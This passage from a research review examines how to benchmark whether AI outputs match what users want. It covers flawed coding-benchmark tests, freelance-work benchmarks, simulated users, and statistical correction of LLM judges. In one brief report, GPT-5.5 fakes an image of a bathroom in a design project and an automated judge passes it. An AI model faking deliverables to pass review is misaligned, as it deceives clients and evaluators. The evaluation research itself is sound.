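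Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. A correct solution that used another name would fail.

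In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one human fix dealt with three separate reports about the same mathematical function. The benchmark's description included only one of those reports, but its tests covered all three.

OpenAI picked these problems because a model often failed them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it comes to about 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16% of the 500. METR's smaller check found that the tests had rejected an acceptable fix for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results needn't conflict, since a fix can solve the reported issue and still not meet a maintainer's other standards.

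OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Developers write issues, code and tests for each other, often during long discussions, so a task's description alone may not contain everything the tests check. Finished work therefore records what people had agreed on by the end, and a model that sees only the first message can't be expected to know all of it.

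Some models may meet unstated requirements because they were trained on the finished code. One problem's tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem didn't mention, and while solving it GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added that parameter. Passing a test this way is little evidence of how well a model infers what people want.

### Freelance work that clients paid for

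*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea beyond code. Its benchmark has 240 projects, mostly real jobs that freelancers had done, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's.

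The evaluators decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as the job they had commissioned. The real clients take no part, so this is third-party annotation with a lot of context. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project, but dropped them because work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. An intent card could have the same weakness if its items cover only what is easy to check.

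The paper reports more than 94% agreement between evaluators. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, says its figure of 94.4% is based on a majority vote of three. But nearly all the work failed when the benchmark came out, and two panels that each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). Unless the researchers measured agreement on a sample with many more passes, the figure is almost no evidence that evaluators could tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. Agreement on newer models' work would be more informative, because more of it passes.

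The best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Later models probably do better, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

These gains show that agents have become much better at carrying out a clear brief. They are weaker evidence that agents can infer what a client left unsaid, because a real client's first message would probably leave out more than these briefs did. The freelancer who had finished the job supplied the brief, and the researchers asked for missing details and removed projects that needed contact with a client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks as well defined and relatively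 self-contained.

An organisation can avoid guessing what a reasonable client would want by testing models on work it wants done. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes such a test at Epoch AI, a research organisation. Six models tried tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Outputs the user never saw

What a user does afterwards is a reaction to one particular output. If the manager read a twelve-page survey and replied "cut this to two pages", the log records a reaction to that survey only. A new model might return three pages for the same prompt, and the log wouldn't show how the manager would react to those.

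The researcher could turn the old correction into a card item, "no longer than two pages", and apply it to the new output. This works when the request makes sense for any output. It doesn't work for "make it less formal", because the new output may already be less formal than the old one.

A card made from corrections also lists only what the old model got wrong. Suppose the manager has six requirements. The old output meets four of them, and the manager complains about the other two. The new output meets those two but fails two that the old one met, such as using euros. The manager never had reason to mention these, so they aren't on the card.

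| | Requirements met | Items from the log met |
|---|---|---|
| Old output | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| New output | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

The old and new outputs are equally good by the manager's full list, but judging them by the log makes the new one look perfect and the old one useless. Running more tasks won't remove this bias. Using an accepted output as the reference causes the opposite error, because the new output then loses marks for harmless differences.

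Automated judges can have a related problem with unfamiliar outputs. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human decisions about earlier models. It then passed far too many projects from two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It did rank the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to notice.

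Other researchers have turned SWE-chat sessions into tasks in which a simulated user responds to whatever a new agent does. This supplies a reaction to every output, but the reaction comes from a language model imitating the developer. To get real users' reactions, researchers can randomly assign people with real requests to the old or new model and compare what each group does after seeing the model's outputs. Some users will still accept a poor answer or leave without complaining.

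## Can intents be constructed by adding or removing details?

Comparing how real users react to two models requires many people with real requests, and some of them won't want strangers to read what they asked. Researchers can avoid recruiting anyone by constructing the intent themselves. They can either remove some details from a complete request and keep the original as the reference, or invent a context for a vague request.

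Suppose the fund manager had typed "Write a two-page analysis of the online education market for the partners of a small investment fund". A researcher who removes details would cut this to "analyse the online education market", give a model the short version, and check whether the output is two pages long and written for the partners. A researcher who invents details would start with only the short version and make up a reader, a length and a purpose.

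The two references differ in how much they can contain about the manager. Let P* be the complete request, P the short one, R the reference made by removal and C the invented context. R comes only from P*, and C comes only from P, so by the data processing inequality

MI(I; R) ≤ MI(I; P*) and MI(I; C) ≤ MI(I; P)

A reference made by removal can therefore contain things the manager wanted that the model never received, but nothing that the manager left out of the complete request. An invented context describes someone who might have typed the five words, so it contains no more information about the actual manager than those words do.

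### Removing details from real requests

Peng removed headings one at a time, but the published example of a complete prompt came from Peng's own tool, which is a weakness. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started from requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant. To test whether models ask for missing information, the researchers built VagueBench, a benchmark of requests whose missing parts they know.

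They began with about 100,000 queries from users who had agreed to share their data. Rules about length and unsafe content removed 48.7% of the queries. Language models then discarded greetings, test messages and queries that depended on an earlier conversation (39.3%), followed by queries that had too little detail for any to be taken out (6.1%). Annotation failed for another 0.9%, which left 4,930 queries, or 5.0% of the input.

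Two copies of GLM-5, a language model, split each query into intents (the tasks the user wanted done) and details of how to do them. GPT-5.4 resolved differences between their results. The average query had 1.4 intents and 4.6 details. Models then wrote two vaguer versions of each query. In the paper's example, a user asks for help summarizing an article's economic implications in five bullet points. The "intent-vague" version keeps the bullet points and the topic but replaces "summarize" with "work on". The "fully vague" version is "Help me work on this article".

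The leading models of spring 2026 rarely asked what the user meant. GPT-5.4 asked a question first for 1.6% of intent-vague queries and 10.8% of fully vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 8.8% and 8.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 2.4% and 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask, and it did so for 88.4% of intent-vague queries and 91.2% of fully vague ones.

VagueBench marks a model wrong for not asking a question about a vague request, even when the missing intent is easy to guess. For example, if a request still mentions an article, five bullet points and economic implications, a summary is a safe guess. A second measure, an F1 score, compares the content of the final answer with the full list of intents and details. Before its training, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete queries, 0.49 on intent-vague ones and 0.38 on fully vague ones. Vagueness lowered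 its score by up to 0.20, but it was 0.42 short of a perfect score even when the prompt contained everything on the list.

### What the kappas validate

Two graduate students checked the annotations. They and GLM-5 each listed the intents and details in 50 complete queries without seeing the others' lists. Agreement (kappa) was 0.87 between the students, and 0.83 and 0.81 between the individual students and the model.

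These figures don't fit the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which the items for comparison were all those that at least one of the three had listed. Two annotators could then agree that an item was absent only if the third alone had listed it. Let x, y and z be the numbers of items that only the first, only the second and only the third annotator listed. For the first two annotators,

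κ ≤ 2z / (2z + x + y)

If z is the smallest of the three numbers, the right-hand side is at most 0.5. The same bound holds for the other pairs with the letters swapped, so at least one of the three kappas should be 0.5 or lower. The researchers may also have included items that none of the three listed, which would raise all three values.

Even if the kappas are right, they show only that GLM-5 reads a complete query much as people do. Both the students and the model would list "five bullet points" whether the user needed exactly five or typed the first number that came to mind. Nobody asked the users what they wanted, and the researchers couldn't trace them because the queries had no identifying details. So when intents are constructed by removing details, the judge relies on the complete query instead of the vague one, but nobody has checked that the complete query describes what the user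 wanted.

The simulated user in VagueBench has the same limitation. It is given the complete query and reveals a detail only if the model asks about it. One query is for a Japanese restaurant in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 per person and ideally with a private room. If a model asks whether any guest has an allergy, the simulated user gives a stock reply such as "no particular preference", because the query doesn't mention allergies. The person who wrote the query may well have had a guest who can't eat shellfish, but VagueBench treats the missing detail as a lack of preference and counts a sensible question as a wasted turn.

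In another check, the students judged whether 100 vague queries needed a clarifying question, and said yes for at least 96% of each kind. They could see the complete query beside the vague one, so they knew what was missing. All 100 queries were vague, so a student who said yes every time would have scored 100%.

The selection of queries also limits what the benchmark can show about ordinary users. In a separate analysis of 5,000 queries from a commercial assistant, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half lacked critical information. VagueBench excludes many such requests and imitates them by shortening requests from people who wrote more. Its models delete certain kinds of phrases, such as the main verb or the answer format. A real user is more likely to leave out what seems obvious, such as the page limit that everyone at the fund already knows.

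### Intents that change during a conversation

Researchers can also spread a complete request over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 forerunner by some of the same researchers, revealed tasks piece by piece. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, added changes of mind. They describe the intent at turn t as

I_t = (f_t, C_t, C_t^rev, y_t)

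where f is the task, C is its details, C^rev is the details the user has revealed so far, and y is the correct answer. A user can reveal a detail, revise one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking a table).

The researchers take a problem from an existing benchmark and make it the user's intent at the last turn. They then work backwards, with GPT-5.1 inventing earlier details and tasks that could have led there. Because the conversation always ends at the original problem, the benchmark's own checker can mark the final answer. This table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model received the whole problem at once, and after six changes over seven turns:

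| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |

On the coding test, which has only 50 problems, GPT-5.5 lost three and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one, while three other models fell to zero. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, and that they had doubled the allowance for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of how well those models follow a changing intent.

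GPT-5.5's score depended on how the user's request changed. On the maths problems, it scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details gradually, 97.0% when the user only revised them, and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. On web research, gradual disclosure lowered its score the most, from 65% to 46%.

Only some of these errors come from losing track of what the user wants. When the researchers restated the current intent at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it received the whole problem at once.

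This design gives a reference that no judge has to interpret, but it tests a narrower skill than working out what a user left unsaid, because the user has stated every detail the checker needs by the last turn. The changes of mind also follow a script, whereas the fund manager would ask for cancellation figures because of something in the first brief. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes a useful control, in which the user accepts a proposed change in one version of a conversation and rejects it in another. A model that fails only when the user accepts the change probably has trouble updating, while one that fails in both versions may just be distracted by the proposal.

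### Hidden requirements in long assistant tasks

*π-BENCH* (2026) tests requirements that users don't state in their opening request. It has five invented users (a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier), each with 20 tasks based on the work routines of experts in the field. The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden requirements, such as a file-naming convention from an earlier session.

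A simulated user tracks what happens to each requirement. The agent may meet it unprompted, ask a question that draws it out, or do neither, in which case the user eventually states it. The benchmark's proactivity score is

(met unprompted + drawn out by a question) / all hidden requirements

A separate checklist measures how completely the agent finished the task. GPT-5.4 scored 67.0% for proactivity and 65.6% for completeness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.5% and 67.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% and 60.0%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity. A ranking by completeness alone would put Kimi slightly above Gemini, even though Kimi's user had to state more than half of the requirements.

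The researchers also removed the earlier sessions that some tasks depended on. Proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points across three models, while completeness fell by 2.5. This is fairly good evidence that agents can learn standing preferences from a user's history, at least when researchers have put the preferences there. An agent could discover every hidden requirement in the benchmark from earlier sessions, from files or by asking. Real users may want things that their sessions and files don't show, or that they can't state when asked.

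GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested, and it also played the user and graded the open-ended work. Experts and other models audited the judgements and disagreed with less than 4% of them, so serious errors in applying the rules are unlikely. But the rules may not match how people behave. An agent gets no credit for asking a general question such as "anything else?", while a real manager might well answer it by saying that the partners never read past page two.

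### Inventing a context for a vague request

Malaviya and colleagues invented contexts, consisting of follow-up questions and answers, for the 1,881 benchmark queries that their three models had classified as needing context. They kept only questions that all three models rated as important. They then asked 251 people to check the contexts for 154 queries. Around 90% of the sets of possible answers were judged realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. "Realistic" meant that a person could plausibly give any of the answers, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring the answers to match the person who sent the query.

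The researchers then compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, the models also received it before answering. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, and the rest were ties.

| Pair | Who saw the context | Human judges | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
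| GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 40–49 | 39–53 |
| | Judges | 41–51 | 54–46 |
| | Judges and models | 53–33 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 59–38 | 47–47 |
| | Judges | 46–36 | 45–55 |
| | Judges and models | 56–24 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 39–54 | 55–39 |
| | Judges | 37–50 | 47–53 |
| | Judges and models | 49–34 | 64–36 |

Only the second condition isolates the effect of giving judges a reference, because the models answered without context, as they did in the first. Among human judges, the same model won each pair in both conditions. Among LLM judges, the winner changed in all three pairs, though Claude and Llama had been nearly tied in the first condition. Human judges reversed their preferences only when the models also received the context and wrote different answers. Those reversals show which models make better use of extra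 information, so they aren't evidence that judges had been wrong about the original answers.

When only the judges saw the context, agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 8 to 11 among LLMs. But human and LLM judges didn't agree more with each other. They preferred the same model in two of the three pairs without context (narrowly in one of them), and in only one pair when just the judges had context. The human results come from 100 queries per pair, so differences of a few points could be chance. Still, the result is a reason to check LLM judges against people, even when the LLMs have a detailed reference.

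GPT-4o chose the answers that made up each context and also competed in the first pair. The researchers kept competing models off the panel of LLM judges, but GPT-4o could still have chosen contexts that suited its own answers. Their later analysis gives some reason to worry about this, because ratings by Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested that GPT-4o's default answers best suited young and middle-aged adults, people on middle to high incomes, and people in Western countries. Human ratings gave this mixed support, with correlations of 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income.

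All of these models date from 2024. Later work finds that newer models still tend to settle on one reading of a vague request. In VagueBench, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely asked questions. This work doesn't show whether today's LLM judges would change their verdicts as easily when shown an invented context.

### Requirements that models meet without being told

Removing a detail from a prompt makes no difference if the model would have supplied it anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often this happens. They used 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. GPT-4o proposed the requirements by reading existing prompts, listing possible failures and examining other models' mistakes. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important.

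They then wrote prompts that each contained ten of a task's 20 requirements and checked the outputs for all 20. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. However, in 41.1% of cases, at least 98% of the outputs met the requirement even though the prompt didn't mention it. Each case is one requirement with one model and one prompt, so the figure doesn't mean models satisfy 41.1% of what a user leaves out.

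Models could fill in some kinds of missing requirement much more often than others. They reached the 98% level in 70.7% of cases for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but in only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Short prompts will therefore look nearly harmless in a benchmark that removes mostly formatting requirements, and much worse in one that removes mostly conditional requirements. Nobody knows which mix is closer to what real users leave out.

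Defaults also change when developers update a model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Researchers who reuse a set of constructed intents should therefore retest the short prompts on each new model. They should also test the complete prompts, which don't always produce the best output. In the same study, performance fell by up to 19% as prompts included more requirements.

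### Simulated users and real ones

Many of these benchmarks need a user to answer the model's questions, and a language model usually plays that role. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent handles customer service requests. Each customer, simulated or human, receives written instructions, and software checks whether the agent made the right changes to a shop's database. The human participants were therefore pursuing assigned goals, like the people who wrote prompts for pictures and backstories.

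The choice of simulator alone changed the results. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels were success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% over five runs with a simulated customer. They measured the gap between people and simulation as

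Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|

where h_i and s_i are the success rates at level i with human and simulated customers, and w_i is that level's share of the human conversations. For participants in the United States, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. The overall averages look much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated customers (the average of the six levels), because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

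Some of the gap must come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that failed in all five runs may have failed through both difficulty and bad luck, and would probably succeed slightly more often in another five runs with the same simulated customer. People succeeded on 30.8% of those tasks. New simulated runs would show how much of the gap is due to luck.

Selection can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all drew from the same tasks. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. An agent tested only on simulated customers encounters fewer customers who misread their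 instructions or forget part of them.

A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people working through all 165 τ-bench tasks. On an index of how closely behaviour and ratings match those of people, different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 against each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulators tended to give complete information early and to cooperate too readily, which made the agent's job easier. Stronger models weren't reliably better simulators. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

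People who bring their own requests say even less. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took about 1,000 real chatbot conversations and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while simulators made by prompting ordinary models wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also disclosed more about themselves and praised the assistant more often. GPT-5.2 wrote the most when it was given a persona to suit the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. It wrote 14 times as many words as real users did, which leaves the assistant far less to guess.

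Training a model on real users' messages may help, but the evidence conflicts. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, UserLM, a model trained this way, came closest to real users on most measures and wrote 90 words per conversation. They expected it to do well because its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations in the comparison. In the τ-bench study, UserLM scored only 62.0, below most of the prompted models. It may have learned how people chat without learning how to carry out a customer's detailed instructions. A simulator that passes a test on one kind of conversation therefore needs to be tested again before researchers use it on a different kind.

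### When constructed intents are good enough

The main advantages of constructed intents are scale and control. Tack and colleagues can convert any benchmark whose answers software can check, and a researcher can give the same intent to ten models or change only one detail. Scale and control are harder to get with first-party cards, because each card belongs to one person with one task.

Constructing intents also helps protect privacy, especially when the context is invented. A researcher can write a card for someone with a medical worry or a dispute at work, topics that volunteers might never bring to a study. Removing details protects privacy less because it starts from real messages, and VagueBench is limited to users who agreed to share theirs.

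Constructed users are too certain about what they want. A card built by removal or invention has a definite value for every item, while the fund manager hasn't decided which countries the report should cover. Constructed preferences may also be too stable. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared three months of real users' behaviour with a synthetic dataset and found that interests drifted at a rate of 0.63 among the real users and 0.17 among the synthetic ones. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only rough.

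Models write much of this material, so the problem of shared guesses returns. If one model invents the context, another answers and a third judges, all three may rely on the same assumptions about the user. Using models from different companies may reduce this problem but won't remove it. Simulated users can also have too much information. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated searchers and pupils couldn't convincingly act as if they lacked information they had, a problem called the "curse of knowledge".

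Constructed intents work well for testing whether a model uses a detail it has been given, or whether it asks before guessing. They are weak evidence of how often real users leave out something important, or how satisfied those users would be with a default answer.

A company with its own assistant could measure part of the difference. It could ask some consenting users, right after they send a detailed request, which details they would happily give up and what they forgot to mention. If they would give up very few details and had forgotten almost nothing, their complete requests could serve as references with little further work.

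## How should outputs be scored against the reference, and how much error can it carry?

Researchers who have a reference, whether the fund manager's card or a complete request that its author has checked, still have to compare outputs with it. If the judge can see which prompt produced an output, the comparison can bring back the circularity that the card is meant to remove. Judges also make mistakes, and these can be serious enough that a worse way of prompting ranks above a better one.

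### A scoring protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the manager gets better reports from a plain sentence or from a tool that expands the sentence under eight headings. The experiment could run like this:

1. The manager writes the intent card, and the researcher seals it before any prompt exists.
2. The manager types a plain request without looking at the card. The tool expands it, and nobody who works on the expanded version sees the card.
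3. The model answers both prompts. Someone removes traces of the prompt's format from the outputs, such as section titles that copy the eight headings.
4. The judge receives the card and one output at a time, in random order and without the prompt. It marks each item as met or not met and quotes the passage that decided it.
5. A separate judge, which never sees the card, checks whether each output followed its own prompt.

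The second step keeps details of the card from leaking into one of the prompts. A researcher who had read the card might add the page limit without noticing while tidying up the expanded prompt. The manager also knows what is on the card, but that knowledge affects both prompts because the tool starts from the manager's sentence.

Hiding the format is harder than hiding the prompt, because the judge may still recognize a report built from eight headings. The researcher can ask the judge to guess each output's format after scoring it. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the judge's preference for one format may have affected the scores. The judge should also receive the whole output, and software should count the pages.

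The fifth step shows whether a report ran to three pages because the model didn't follow the page limit or because the prompt never mentioned it. Adding the two scores would hide this difference.

### Two reports scored by hand

Suppose the manager's plain sentence and the expanded prompt produce these two reports:

| Item on the card | Plain sentence | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Required: about the online education market | Met | Met |
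| Required: no longer than two pages | Met | Not met (three pages) |
| Required: written for the fund's partners | Met | Met |
| Required: covers likely returns and main risks | Met | Met |
| Preference: a source for every figure (weight 3) | Not met (two of nine lack one) | Met |
| Preference: amounts in euros (weight 1) | Met | Met |
| Exclusion: no recommendation | Met | Met |
| Exclusion: no history of online learning | Met | Met |

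Each report meets seven of the eight items, so they tie on a simple count. If the required items and exclusions each counted 1 point and the preferences kept their weights, the expanded prompt would win 9 points to 7. But the partners stop reading after page two, so only the first report serves its purpose.

A better rule is to check the required items first and fail any output that misses one. An output that passes then gets a preference score,

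Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of preference i, and m_i is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. The first report passes with 1/4, or 0.25, and the second fails. The manager should decide in advance whether breaking an exclusion also means failure. Over many tasks, the pass rate is the main result. Preference scores are best compared on tasks where both outputs passed, since otherwise the two averages would cover different tasks.

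Changing the weights from 3 and 1 to 2 and 1 makes no difference to these two reports, but it can matter on a longer card. If the manager also wanted a summary at the top (weight 1), a report with only the sources would beat one with only the euros and the summary by 3 to 2, but the two would tie under the new weights. A researcher should publish the ranking under both sets of weights.

The first report also gives the share of customers who cancel each year, which the manager hadn't thought to ask for but turns out to want. Letting judges award bonus points for such extras would probably reward padding. Instead, the judge can list any content that no item covers, and the manager, without knowing which prompt produced it, can mark it as useful, harmless or unwelcome. These marks belong in a separate column of the results.

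Sometimes the manager would be happy with either of two different reports, such as an overview of Europe or a close look at Germany. The judge can score the output against each of the two and keep the higher score. It shouldn't pick the easier items from each, because a report that is half European overview and half German case study might not satisfy the manager.

### How marking errors change a comparison

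Suppose the researcher repeats this for many users and counts how many outputs pass. Let p be the share that truly fit what the users wanted. Sensitivity (Se) is the chance that the judge passes an output that fits, and specificity (Sp) is the chance that it fails one that doesn't. The judge passes a share p·Se correctly and (1 − p)(1 − Sp) by mistake, so the observed pass rate is

o = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

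| | True rate | Se | Sp | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Format B | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Format B, more lenient judging | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

If the judge is equally accurate on both formats, then

o_A − o_B = (Se + Sp − 1)(p_A − p_B)

The factor Se + Sp − 1, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it is 0.7, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. The better format still comes first, but the researcher needs more outputs to detect the gap. With perfect marking and different tasks for each format, about 350 outputs per format would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With this judge, the number rises to about 720.

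Errors do more damage when they differ between formats. If specificity falls to 0.5 for format B only, the judge passes half of B's bad outputs, and B appears to beat A by 0.74 to 0.69. The order reverses once B's specificity drops below 0.625. It could easily drop that far if format B makes outputs look more thorough or more carefully aimed at a particular reader. Adding tasks won't remove an error that always favours the same format, just as it won't remove the error from outsiders' misreadings of a prompt.

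Se and Sp compare the judge's verdicts with what users wanted, so they include mistakes in the cards as well as mistakes in reading them. If the judge's mistakes depend only on what the card requires, the overall J is the J of the cards multiplied by the J of the judge's reading. Suppose a perfect reading of the cards would give the right verdict on 90% of fitting outputs and 90% of unfitting ones, and the judge reads the cards with the same accuracy. Each stage then has a J of 0.8, so the overall J is 0.64, and a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.4.

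### Correcting the observed rate

A researcher who knows Se and Sp can work backwards to the true rate. Collecting the terms in p gives

o = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and therefore

p = (o + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For format A, it gives (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.70, which is the true rate.

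The correction assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. It also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the outputs being scored as on the sample used to measure them, which is hard to guarantee. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The researchers measured its sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Their sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and they say it is plausible but untested that the error rates carry over.

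Correcting two formats' scores with the same pair of error rates can widen a false lead. Correcting format B's score of 0.74 with format A's specificity gives 0.77, which increases B's false lead over A from 5 points to 7. Using B's own specificity of 0.5 gives 0.60, the correct value.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger reversal in real data. Two models answered biology questions from a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09), but it did better on Qwen's (0.38). Correcting each model with its own error rates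 removed the false ranking, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and distrusting a shared correction if the difference is large. But a shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On maths questions, the two values of J were statistically indistinguishable and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still made Gemma appear significantly less accurate. J can also be identical when the errors are very different. If sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.6 for one format but 0.7 and 0.8 for another, J is 0.5 for both. With a true rate of 0.60 for each, the observed rates would be 0.70 and 0.50. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's checklist includes reporting both.

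The choice between shared and separate error rates also affects significance tests. Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018), in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, studied eBay search results that contractors had labelled as relevant or not. Average relevance rose from 0.626 to 0.639 between two samples, with a p-value of 0.011. An in-house expert then checked 143 labels and found that the contractors recognised 43 of 59 relevant results and 67 of 84 irrelevant ones. After correction for these labelling errors, the averages were 0.805 and 0.828, but the p-value was 0.841, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was illusory.

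Their test treats the errors in the two corrected averages as independent, although both corrections came from the same 143 checks. If the contractors were equally accurate on both samples, the correction only divides the difference by J, which can't make a significant difference nonsignificant. The higher p-value makes sense if accuracy may have changed between samples, which is possible because the contracting firm may have used different people. In that case, each sample needed its own checks. Comparing two prompt formats also requires separate checks for each, since a researcher has no reason to assume that a judge is equally accurate on both.

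### Calibrating a cheap judge on users' own verdicts

The labels used to measure a judge's errors should come from the users who made the requests. Labels from outsiders would show only how well the judge predicts outsiders' labels. If users label a few hundred outputs, researchers can use those labels to choose a judge and correct its scores.

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft chose a judge this way for its Bing search engine, where it was using language models for most offline measurements by late 2022. Real searchers marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, which gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. The researchers then looked for the model and prompt that agreed best with the searchers. Their version of GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than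 typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost, while Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate.

In a separate test on 3,000 labelled documents, GPT-4's agreement with the original labels depended heavily on the prompt. Those labels came from trained assessors who had also written the search topics. GPT-4's kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompt designs, and from 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 rewordings of the best design. The researchers couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do well, but they could choose one by testing. The version that scored best on half of the documents beat the unreworded prompt on the other half in 989 of 1,000 random splits.

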